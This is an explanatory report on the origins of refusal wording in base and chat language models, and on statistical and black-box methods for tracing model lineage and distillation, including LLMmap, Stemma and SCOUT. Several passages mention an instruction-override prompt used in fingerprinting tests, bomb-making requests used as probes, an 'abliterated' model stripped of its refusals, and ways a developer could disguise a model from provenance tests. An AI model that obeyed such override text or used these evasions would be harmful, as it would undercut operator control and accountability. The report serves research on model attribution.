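In September 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base models and their chat versions. The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (whose chat version is Vicuna). The researchers used greedy decoding and counted an answer as a refusal if it started with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions and the chat versions 90%. The base models' true rate may be higher, because lists of stock phrases miss more of their refusals than of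 the chat versions'.

A base model also needs a cue to answer a request. Qwen's base model worked with the special markers that its chat version uses to separate the user's words from the assistant's. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense with such markers, so the researchers labelled the two speakers in plain words. For LLaMA, they left out Vicuna's usual system prompt, which describes a polite AI assistant and might have prompted refusals by itself.

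Many of the Qwen and Gemma refusals looked like a chat model's. Both models were trained after ChatGPT's release, so they could have learned the wording from its outputs. LLaMA 1 could have learned little or none of it that way, because all of its web text dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the instructions, but in short, blunt statements, while Vicuna, which had been fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, gave long, moralising explanations. LLaMA also tended to refuse on the grounds of not understanding or not knowing how, especially when the researchers pushed its internal states toward refusing. They called these incompetent refusals.

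LLaMA's refusals suggest that a model can learn to refuse from ordinary human text, but that a chatbot's polished style must come from another source. One of the researchers later guessed that the model learned to refuse from people online, who very often write that they're sorry, they can't help, and they don't know how to do something. If so, a base model that declines when asked to continue a conversation with an assistant is making a reasonable prediction.

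Some readers of the results doubted that all three models were really base models. One suspected that the developers had done some safety fine-tuning before release, and suggested testing Pythia, a model family with public training data. Another pointed to the technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, which says that its pretraining data included text written by earlier Qwen models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data". This reader expected that Qwen 1.5 had been trained similarly, which would also explain why a supposed base model could follow a chat format. Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and the same reader guessed that removing harmful continuations had made refusals more likely.

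The researchers conceded much of this. They listed the lack of information about Qwen's and Gemma's pretraining as a limitation, and one of them accepted the evidence for synthetic data in Qwen2 after first questioning it. He maintained that a model trained on filtered text, or on some instruction data late in pretraining, was still trained to predict the next word. The reply was that nobody disputed this, and that the doubt was about whether the words came from the internet.

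The researchers also tested the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was trained on the Pile, a dataset from 2020. It refused 13% of the harmful requests. With Vicuna's system prompt added in front, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were incompetent. The reader who had raised Qwen's data no longer considered it a general explanation because of LLaMA 1, but still thought that filtering and ChatGPT text probably accounted for much of newer base models' eloquence.

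This conclusion seems right, but one added paragraph can raise a model's refusal rate from 13% to 100%, so a base model's rate depends as much on the prompt as on its training data. The wording of the refusals is more informative. The choice of model also matters. *MLLMEraser* (2025) reports that the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, which handles images as well as text, refuses sensitive requests "despite receiving no specialized alignment". Qwen's developers included instruction data in Qwen2's pretraining, so the refusals could easily come from that. Olmo's base model, whose refusals came up in the previous section, is a better test case because its corpus is open.

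### Refusals added to pretraining on purpose

Some researchers now deliberately add refusals to pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took web pages that their classifiers had given the two highest harmfulness scores and had language models turn each one into a dialogue in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines. The refusal has to acknowledge the request without judging the person, state clearly that the speaker can't fulfil it, briefly explain why, offer an alternative where appropriate and stay respectful. To make the resulting dataset, RefuseWeb, more varied, the researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher.

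SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, was trained on this data, rewritten versions of less harmful pages, moral lessons in the style of web articles, and tags that mark unsafe passages. Before any fine-tuning, it produced harmful text for 11% of test prompts, compared with 44% for a model pretrained in the standard way. This difference can't be attributed to the refusals alone, since SafeLM also trained on the other material. The measure counts harmful completions, so a model could improve its score by changing the subject instead of refusing.

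In a second experiment, Maini and colleagues added the materials one at a time. They tested the resulting models after ordinary instruction and safety tuning, followed by fine-tuning on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
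| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |

The second row counts against the guess that filtering made Gemma refuse. Removing harmful pages made this model slightly more likely to comply, perhaps because its training data had no examples of harmful requests being handled. The evidence is indirect, since the models were much smaller than Gemma 2 9B and had been fine-tuned twice before the test. But adding refusals made them refuse more often, which filtering alone had not done.

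Contamination is harder to identify when developers deliberately train a base model to refuse. An investigator who found courteous, reasoned refusals in SafeLM's base model might blame stray ChatGPT conversations, even though the developers had planned the refusals. And because language models wrote RefuseWeb's dialogues, the dataset may well contain those models' stock phrases. SafeLM's base model could then repeat another company's wording from data its developers chose, even if no one intended to copy that wording.

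The changed labels can help show whether a model learned to refuse from RefuseWeb or from chatbot conversations posted online. A model trained on RefuseWeb should also refuse when the speakers are a student and a teacher, while refusals learned from posted conversations should depend more on the presence of an AI assistant. Nobody seems to have used the labels this way, and the test would need a comparison with models like Pythia, because a base model may refuse as a teacher simply because real teachers do.

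*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeLM as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model, though a company that keeps its data secret could have trained one without telling anyone. The paper's own method also changes the pretraining text but teaches no refusal sentences. It inserts a classifier's verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" after each passage of up to about 100 words, and after an unsafe passage it also adds the marker that ends a text. A model trained this way should print verdicts and stop abruptly, which would be easy to distinguish from ChatGPT's apology.

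### Checks for web contamination

The most direct check is to give the same requests to the base model and the chat model. If only the chat model uses a phrase, the developer's later training probably introduced it or at least made it common. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports an example from ordinary prose: "testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in its collection of English text written by language models, compared with 7 in a comparable human collection. The phrase is common in instruction-tuned models from several companies but rare or absent in base models. The paper suggests that the companies tuned their models on text from other models. This explanation fits better than a web source, since the base models were trained on web text too.

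However, a base model may be able to produce a phrase but rarely do so until later training amplifies it, as reinforcement learning did with "Okay" in Olmo. Sampling may miss such a phrase. If one refusal in 10,000 named OpenAI, an investigator would need about 30,000 refusals for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. With access to the weights, an investigator can read the probability directly, which is quicker. xAI later released the weights of Grok-1, so an investigator could give the model the beginning of the malware refusal, up to "it goes against", and compare the probability of "OpenAI's" with those of "xAI's" and "Google's". The same test on other base models of similar age would show whether they all give "OpenAI's" the highest probability after being trained on the web of 2023. If they do, Grok's slip needs no special explanation.

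A training cut-off date can rule out the web as the source of a model's refusal wording. A model whose data ends in March can't have picked up the wording of a chatbot released in May, whereas a later cut-off only makes it possible. The date has to cover all the pretraining data, because a developer may report when its web crawl ended but add newer synthetic text afterwards. Qwen2's instruction data shows that this is a real possibility. Older models such as LLaMA 1 and Pythia are useful for comparison because any refusal phrase they produce readily was probably in use before ChatGPT.

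Where the corpus is open, an investigator can search it. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a public tool that counts exact phrases in four large collections: Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4. C4 comes from a single crawl in 2019, so its count shows how often a phrase occurred on the web before modern chatbots. The investigator can compare the phrase's rate per million words in C4 with its rate in a newer corpus to see whether it spread after ChatGPT appeared. The search should include the surrounding text, because a customer-service script and a pasted ChatGPT answer can contain the same apology.

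If the suspect model's training corpus is closed, failing to find a refusal's wording in another corpus is only weak evidence that it didn't come from the web. Ai2 (the Allen Institute) discusses a similar problem with phrases that appear in a few published books and nowhere in a web snapshot. One such phrase doesn't prove where the wording originated, but many in the same text are evidence that it draws on books. Likewise, if many odd refusals occur in one fine-tuning dataset but in no searchable web collection, the model is unlikely to have picked them up from the web by accident.

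It also matters whether the model only repeats a well-known phrase now and then, as it might after training on stray web text, or has adopted another model's whole way of refusing. Grok's malware answer matched more than a phrase, since it had the refusal, reason, safer alternative and closing question of a complete chatbot reply. But people post complete replies online, so one such answer can't show whether Grok picked up web text or adopted another model's way of refusing. Deciding that would take hundreds of Grok's refusals from December 2023, including many on subjects where OpenAI's name never came up.

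Even when two companies' chat models match in overall style, their base models need to be compared. *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that a classifier could identify which of several similarly prepared web datasets a passage came from. The classifier also did well on random text from models trained on those datasets, so a model takes on some of the style of its pretraining corpus. Two companies that both start from FineWeb may therefore end up with similar models without either having used the other's outputs. If their base models resemble each other as closely as their chat models do, the shared web text may be enough to explain the similarity. A similarity that appears only in the chat models points to something the companies did after pretraining.

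## Testing whether two models share a base model

Most companies offer only a finished chat model, so an investigator can rarely compare two base models directly. Black-box tests use only a model's answers. Some identify which known model is answering, and others test whether a developer started from another model's weights. Refusals are more useful for identifying a model than for testing whether it shares a base with another, because a developer can replace them without changing the base model.

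### Identifying a model from eight answers

Security testers often want to know which model an application runs, because an attack designed for one model may fail on another. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), an early tool for identifying the model, sends the application eight queries and compares the answers with those of 42 known model versions.

One of the eight is a request for bomb-making instructions. Network scanners can identify an operating system by sending it malformed data and examining how it responds. Pasquini and colleagues treat refusals as a similar kind of error message, whose wording can differ between model versions.

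A good query draws different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts. Harmful requests meet the second condition well because models refuse them whatever role the operator has given them. In tests, adding text that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions raised accuracy by 4% for a question about who created the model, but made little difference for harmful requests.

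The other seven queries are two questions about the model's identity, two about its training data, one about climate change, one about whether 9/11 was real, and a greeting that mixes English, French and Spanish. Models often get their own identity wrong. Two open models, SOLAR and OpenChat, identified themselves as OpenAI's models, which the researchers attribute to training on other models' outputs. A wrong answer still helps identify a model if the model gives it consistently.

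LLMmap turns each query and answer into an embedding and passes the eight pairs to a small neural network, which picks the most likely version. To train the network, Pasquini and colleagues collected answers from each model in 75 setups with different system prompts, temperatures and added instructions or documents. In tests on system prompts left out of its training data, it identified the right version 95.3% of the time with all eight queries and about 90% with the first three.

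A second version of the tool summarises the eight answers as a list of numbers, called a signature, and finds the closest match in a database. Users can add new models without retraining the network. This version was right 91% of the time for models used in its training and 81% of the time for models that weren't.

The version that chooses from a fixed list of models was least accurate on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%. It often confused that model with Smaug, which another company had made by fine-tuning Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For an investigator tracing lineage, this identification error is a clue that the two models are related.

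Pasquini and colleagues also simulated an operator who replaced every answer that contained a stock refusal phrase or the name of the model or its maker. Accuracy fell by more than 50%. Because they blocked both kinds of answer together, the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from refusals. Accuracy recovered to a comparable level when they switched to other kinds of query, and reached about 90% with sets of 30 everyday prompts, such as requests for a film recommendation. An investigator can therefore identify a model without refusals, but needs more queries to do so.

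A further experiment shows that refusals can be badly misleading about lineage. The researchers compared the signature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with those of five models that others had made from it. The closest match was an "abliterated" version, altered so that it would stop refusing, and the most distant was UltraMedical, fine-tuned on medical data. When asked how to build a bomb, the original's reply was "I can't provide information on how to build a bomb," while UltraMedical's began "I must emphasize that" and called the request inappropriate and illegal. UltraMedical's output also named OpenAI as its developer. Anyone judging by refusals would have wrongly concluded that neither the abliterated version nor UltraMedical descended from Llama.

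### Identifying a model by its writing style

A classifier can identify which of the major chat models wrote an ordinary answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

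They then altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bold type | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

The models' answers differ in wording, since accuracy stayed high when the words were shuffled. They also differ in content, since paraphrasing and translating the answers did not make them much harder to tell apart. These figures apply when the classifier is trained on paraphrased examples. A classifier trained only on the original answers might do worse on altered ones.

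Style is a poor guide to the base model. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a classifier distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from its own chat version 96.8% of the time. When they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned one copy of Qwen's base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier separated the two copies 98.9% of the time.

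A classifier trained on answers from five other models, but not Grok, attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It had to choose one of those five, so the figure shows only which of them Grok resembled most. Shared fine-tuning data could produce that resemblance even if Grok and ChatGPT had unrelated base models.

### Comparing agreement with unrelated models

Testing whether two models share a base model requires a trait that fine-tuning is less likely to erase. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares the first token that models produce after short, random pieces of text. Fine-tuning usually changes only some of these predictions, so a fine-tuned model should still match its base model more often than an unrelated model would.

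For $T$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the agreement between a suspect model $g$ and a possible parent $f$ is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_j) = g(x_j)\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two models give the same token and 0 otherwise. No fixed value of $\mu$ proves lineage, because unrelated models agree too. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also measure the suspect's agreement $\mu_i$ with each of several control models, which do similar work but are not its ancestors. For every control, the null hypothesis is $\mu \le \mu_i$, meaning that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more than with that control. The investigator claims lineage only after rejecting all of these hypotheses.

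The test requires only the ability to send prompts and read the first token of each answer. The prompts must not have obvious continuations. "To be or not to" is useless because nearly every model continues with "be". Harmful requests have the same weakness, since many chat models begin their refusals with "I" or "Sorry".

### A worked example with three possible parents

In a hypothetical example, an investigator thinks that a startup built its model on model A, B or C, and chooses models D, E and F as controls. The investigator gives all seven models the same 500 prompts. The startup's model agrees most often with A, on 200 prompts. If it had agreed most often with a control, the procedure would have ended without naming a base model.

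The next step is to compare A with each of the other five models. The standard test for a difference between two proportions uses

$$z = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_k}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/T}}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the suspect's agreement with the other model and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the two rates. For B, which agrees with the suspect on 34.6% of prompts, $\bar\mu = 0.373$ and $z = 0.054/0.0306 = 1.77$. The corresponding p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large if A and B were really equally close to the suspect, is 0.039.

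A single comparison usually counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05, but five independent comparisons at that level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Holm–Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4, and so on up to 0.05. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its limit.

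| Compared with A | Agreement with suspect | $z$ | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (control) | 25.0% | 5.06 | 0.0000002 | 0.0100 |
| E (control) | 28.0% | 4.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0125 |
| C (possible parent) | 30.0% | 3.31 | 0.0005 | 0.0167 |
| D (control) | 34.2% | 1.90 | 0.029 | 0.0250 |
| B (possible parent) | 34.6% | 1.77 | 0.039 | 0.0500 |

All five p-values are below 0.05, but the one for D exceeds its corrected limit, so the investigator can't name A as the parent. If the agreement rates stayed the same with 1,000 prompts, the p-values for D and B would drop to 0.004 and 0.006. Every comparison would then pass, and the investigator could name A.

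The correction doesn't account for using the same prompts to pick the leader and to test it. If A and B were equally close to the suspect and all other candidates were much further away, either could come out as the leader by luck, and the chance of wrongly naming one of them could reach about 10%. Using one set of prompts to pick the leader and another to test it avoids this.

### What the agreement test gets wrong

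Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on two collections totaling more than 600 models, each with 4 billion parameters or fewer. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true parent–descendant pairs (its recall). When the investigator named a single suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100%.

In the collection of smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. This tradeoff is unusual for a statistical test, and it occurs because the null hypothesis concerns similarity, which can have causes other than lineage. With enough prompts, the test also picks up small but real similarities from other sources, such as overlapping training data. A tiny p-value rules out luck in the choice of prompts, but it doesn't rule out these other causes.

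The choice of controls matters just as much. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied one. If the suspect writes code and the controls do not, any other coding model will look like its parent. If a control is secretly descended from the real parent, it will agree with the suspect so often that it hides the link. A developer could also disguise a model by altering its answers, and the researchers did not test for that.

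### Looking for inherited mistakes

First-token agreement also depends on the markers and system prompt that a chat service usually wraps around the user's text. These can change the first token even if the model would choose the same answer to a question. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using multiple-choice questions and recording only which option the model chose, regardless of how the model phrases its reply.

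Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that a model's descendants inherit its choices, especially its unusual mistakes. Correct answers are weak evidence of lineage, since most capable models give them. The researchers start with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and ask the possible parent each one four times, changing the order of the options. They keep questions on which the parent usually picks the same wrong option, with some confidence, and an unrelated model answers differently. They then select the best 40.

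The suspect then answers the 40 questions in all four orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the parent's choice. An answer with no recognisable option, such as a refusal, counts as a mismatch. The investigator needs the parent's token probabilities to choose the questions, but needs only text from the suspect.

In one example, the possible base model was Qwen-2.5-7B. Its chat version made the same choice as the base model on 32 of 40 randomly chosen questions, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

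Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. The related models included fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions, and models fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers. With the score threshold set so that no more than 1% of unrelated pairs passed, the test found 87.8% of the related ones. A related pair was therefore about 88 times as likely to pass as an unrelated pair (the likelihood ratio). If an investigator initially thought there was a 1% chance that two models were related, a pass would raise that to 47%, which is still not enough for an accusation. The ratio is uncertain because the researchers set the threshold on the same pairs they used to measure accuracy, and the 1% limit allowed at most six of the 672 unrelated pairs to pass.

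The test did even better across different operator settings, which included role-play instructions, added documents and different temperatures, finding 93.5% of related pairs at the same false-alarm rate. But all the suspect models in this experiment were standard chat versions without further fine-tuning, which made them easier to recognise.

The researchers also ran LLMmap and the agreement test on their 770 pairs. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one (guessing gives 0.5). Stemma scored 0.967, LLMmap 0.665 and the agreement test 0.556. The agreement test's score is partly unfair to Nikolić and colleagues, because it uses the raw agreement rate without comparing it with controls. But most of the gap comes from the format of the prompts. When every model received plain text without chat markers,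 the agreement test scored 0.988 and Stemma 0.965, although Stemma still found more of the related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate (89.8% against 81.6%). The simpler agreement test is therefore a serious alternative for open models, where the investigator controls the format, but Stemma is the safer choice for a consumer chat service.

Stemma also has limits. Weak models may not answer multiple-choice questions reliably enough, and a developer who knew that the questions came from MMLU could train a model to answer them differently.

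### Using the order of the training data

Both of these tests can falsely indicate shared weights when two models were trained on similar data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, report that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Their own test avoids this problem by using the order of the training examples, which two separate training runs would share only by chance.

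Models retain examples from late in training slightly better than examples from early on. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should predict one developer's late examples no better than the early ones, even if it trained on the same texts. A model descended from that developer's model should predict the late examples slightly better, because it inherits what the parent retained. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the parent's training run.

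The investigator takes $n$ examples from the parent's training data, records each one's position $t_i$ in the training order, and measures the probability that the suspect gives to its text $x_i$. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the investigator divides by the probability from an unrelated reference model. The statistic is the rank correlation

$$\rho = \operatorname{rankcorr}\left(\log\frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{reference}}(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

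which should be close to zero for an unrelated model and positive for a descendant. To get a p-value, the investigator compares $\rho\sqrt{(n-2)/(1-\rho^2)}$ with a t-distribution, which for large $n$ is almost the same as the normal curve.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 examples gives a test statistic of about 1 and a p-value of 0.16, which is too weak to count as evidence. The same correlation over a million examples gives a test statistic of 10 and a p-value of about $10^{-23}$.

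Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, whose training order is public. The p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. The clearest failures were three of the smallest Pythia models, with 1.4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had removed the evidence of their origin, but it had also made them much worse than their parent at predicting ordinary text.

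The test also exposed a labelling error in a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model was supposedly trained on a deduplicated version of its dataset, but its memory of the training texts showed no link to the order of that version. It matched the order of the original dataset instead, with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$. This distinction would have been hard to make with an agreement test, because the two datasets contain mostly the same texts.

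The main obstacle is that only the parent model's developer knows the training order, unless it has published the data. So an outsider could not run the test on a suspected copy of most commercial models, but the developer could run it privately or disclose part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. The suspected copy's token probabilities help but are not essential, since the investigator can estimate them roughly from its answers.

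A variant of the test uses only text that the suspect model has already written, and looks for phrases that text shares with early and late training examples. It needed several hundred thousand tokens to give consistent results and worked much less well on repetitive text, so it would be very poorly suited to a collection of stock refusals.

### When refusal wording adds evidence

None of these lineage tests depends on refusals, which add very little evidence about whether two models share a base model. Developers usually teach refusals after the base model is finished, and replacing them takes little data. Kim and Kim taught each new style with only 256 safety examples. Differences in refusal wording should therefore hardly lower an investigator's confidence in a shared base model that the other tests support.

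Refusals are more useful for identifying which version of a model a developer started from. Stemma's benchmark counts a base model and its chat version as relatives, so a high score may not show which of them is the ancestor. Suppose the tests have already linked a suspect to Llama-3.1-8B, and that "I can't fulfill that request" appears in 60% of models fine-tuned from the chat version but only 5% of those fine-tuned from the base version. Finding the template would favour the chat version by 12 to 1, while its absence would favour the base version by only about 2.4 to 1. These rates are invented, but an investigator could measure the real ones, because developers have published many descendants of popular open models. The comparison should include models fine-tuned from the base version on the chat version's answers, since these can pick up the template without inheriting the chat version's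 weights.

Refusal wording also helps when a company has probably done no further training. A startup that puts its own name on an existing chat model may change only the system prompt, which affects the model's refusals less than its stated identity. The refusals to a few dozen harmful requests could then suggest which models to test as possible parents, which avoids sending thousands of prompts to every model on the market. If the weights are available, comparing them directly is better.

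LLMmap's signature already includes the model's answer to the bomb request, so a matching refusal is not additional evidence. It is additional evidence alongside Stemma's score, which comes from multiple-choice answers. However, a developer who fine-tuned on the parent's answers could have copied both the refusals and some of the mistakes.

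## Testing whether a model was trained on another's outputs

A model trained on the outputs of another company's model may share none of its weights. It can also have a different architecture, size and set of tokens, so tests for inherited weights don't apply. It has only learned to write somewhat like the other model, and it has also learned from a great deal of other text.

Developers often mix answers from several teachers, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. They may keep only correct solutions, delete refusals, or have a second model rewrite all the answers. The possible teachers may also have learned from each other. If a student writes like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, its real teacher could be another model that trained on R1's answers.

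### Sentence patterns that students inherit

In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tested a small version of the problem. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on answers from one of five teacher models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. These students learned to summarise texts, answer reasoning questions or follow general instructions. The researchers then tried to identify each student's teacher from the student's text, a task where random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

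Two obvious ways to identify a student model's teacher failed. The first was to pick the candidate that best predicted the student's text, but this was often not the actual teacher. The second was to compare vocabulary or meaning, but a classifier that used only these similarity scores had an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing.

Grammar worked better. The researchers labelled each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and found the 50 most common sequences of four labels in the teachers' answers. They trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by these sequences, then applied it to the students' answers. For comparison, they trained one classifier on counts of words and runs of up to four words, and built another on BERT, an older language model.

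| Task | Part-of-speech sequences | Word counts | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 60% | 58% | 46% |
| Medical summaries (PubMed) | 71% | 68% | 55% |
| Film review summaries (Rotten Tomatoes) | 54% | 44% | 40% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69% | 56% | 44% |
| OpenbookQA | 51% | 48% | 38% |
| QuaRel | 59% | 50% | 35% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 55% | 56% | 51% |

These accuracies come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for three of the tasks, but the ranking is the same. Part-of-speech sequences beat word counts on six of the seven tasks, by 2 to 13 percentage points. At its best, the classifier is still wrong almost three times in ten. It also has to name one of the five candidates even when the real teacher isn't among them.

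A refusal shows what these sequences capture. The first two sentences below have identical grammar but share no two consecutive words, so a search for matching phrases would find nothing.

| Pronoun | Modal verb | Adverb | Verb | Preposition | Determiner | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | can | not | assist | with | that | request |
| I | will | not | comply | with | this | instruction |
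| You | should | not | park | near | the | entrance |

All three sentences contain the same four sequences of four labels, the first of which is pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb. If a student model learned to refuse from a teacher and then changed the words, the sequences would remain. But the third sentence isn't a refusal, and many people write sentences like it. A single match is therefore weak evidence, and the method depends on how often each sequence occurs across hundreds of answers. A model's ordinary answers provide far more sequences to count than its stock refusals do.

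### Comparing the student with an earlier version

A student's preference for one teacher's text is hard to interpret without knowing what the student preferred before. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), Rawat, Chen and colleagues therefore compare the student with an earlier model from the same family. They have every candidate teacher answer the same $N$ prompts, then give candidate $k$ the score

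$$f_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_R\big(y_i^{(k)}\big) - \ell_S\big(y_i^{(k)}\big)\right]$$

where $y_i^{(k)}$ is the candidate's answer to prompt $i$ and $\ell$ is its average loss per token, measured on the student $S$ and on the earlier model $R$, called the reference. The candidate with the highest score is the likeliest teacher.

Suppose the reference model has an average loss of 1.20 on teacher A's answers and 0.80 on teacher B's, while the student has 0.90 and 0.65. Both models predict B's text better than A's, perhaps because B writes simply. But the student improves on the reference by 0.30 for A and only 0.15 for B, so the method identifies A as the teacher.

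In controlled tests, the researchers fine-tuned four small models on maths answers from three teacher models and kept the 19 students that improved. The candidate teachers were those three and a fourth model that had taught none of the students. The method identified the true teacher for all 19 students. Ranking the candidates by the student's loss alone identified it for 29% of the students taught by Llama 3.3 and none of the others. For one student, 32 training examples were enough to rank the true teacher first.

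The method also picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of all seven public models that developers had openly trained on R1's answers. But accuracy fell to zero when the researchers scored only R1's final answers, without its written-out reasoning. Many commercial models hide their full reasoning, so the test is least reliable for some of the teachers that companies care about most.

Unusual instructions to the teacher can also hide the connection. When Llama 3.3 wrote its solutions in a special format, the method identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. Showing each candidate a few of the student's answers first, so that it would imitate the format, raised this to three. Using a base model as the reference for students that started from a chat model could also reduce accuracy from 100% to zero.

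Naming the best candidate is easier than deciding whether any candidate taught the student. To decide this, Rawat and colleagues measure the gap between the two highest scores and require it to be significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of prompts. They set the threshold using other students with known teachers. The test detected all 12 students of the two reasoning teachers but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out long reasoning. When they excluded the true teacher from the candidates and its students from the data used to set the threshold, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

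They also tried the method on models with undisclosed training. For Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, they used its November 2024 preview as the reference, and DeepSeek's R1 ranked first by a wide margin on both prompt sets. R1 was released in January 2025 and QwQ-32B that March, so the dates fit. This is the most convincing of their cases because the reference is so close to the final model. They had no suitable reference for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so they used GPT-2 XL, which is far too old to support a conclusion. They present all these cases as preliminary.

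Models trained on another model's outputs pick up some habits unrelated to the task. OpenAI's o1 uses unusual characters outside the basic English set. Rawat and colleagues scored o1's answers twice, first as written and then with those characters replaced by codes. The replacement worsened the score by 0.057 to 0.073 for four models trained on o1's answers, compared with at most 0.037 for nine models with no expected link to o1. The researchers tested only 100 prompts and treat the difference as a clue.

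### When there is no earlier version

An outsider often can't get a suitable reference or the student's token probabilities. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) return to part-of-speech sequences, which require only text. Their method, SCOUT, counts sequences of three to five labels and averages the counts into a profile for each candidate. It drops the 15% of sequences that best fit every candidate equally, then measures how far each of the student's answers is from each profile.

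Some candidates write in such an ordinary way that every model looks close to them. SCOUT corrects for this with

$$Z_k = \frac{d_k - m_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $d_k$ is the average distance of the student's answers from candidate $k$'s profile, $m_k$ is the average distance of the other candidates' answers from that profile, and $\sigma_k$ is how much the other candidates' distances vary. The lowest $Z$ marks the likeliest teacher.

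Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student's average distance is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.28 from candidate B, so B looks closer. The other candidates are on average 0.42 from A, with a spread of 0.06, and 0.31 from B, with a spread of 0.05. That gives $Z=-2.0$ for A and $-0.6$ for B. The student is unusually close to A but not to B, because almost all the other candidates are close to B too.

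Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that various groups had made by further training models distilled from R1. For ten of the 12, this further training included none of R1's answers. SCOUT identified R1 as the source for all 12, on both maths and conversation prompts. The older part-of-speech classifier identified R1 for 9 models on maths prompts and 1 on conversation prompts. The reference-based method matched SCOUT on maths prompts when the reference was the model from before distillation, but identified only 3 when the investigator mistakenly used a reference already trained on R1's answers. On conversation prompts, it identified at most 4.

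SCOUT can also return no match. In a separate test on 19 newly trained students for each kind of prompt, it identified the teacher of 18 maths students and 15 conversation students. When the true teacher was not among the candidates, it returned no match for every student.

A model may carry traces of two teachers at once. After Dream-7B was trained on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its grammar had moved toward both. However, the researchers knew which teachers to look for, and an investigator usually doesn't. Exact identification was also much less accurate when the candidates included close relatives of the true teacher. Enough further fine-tuning could make the original teacher impossible to identify, so failing to detect a teacher does not show that the developer never used one.

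### Turning similarity into a p-value

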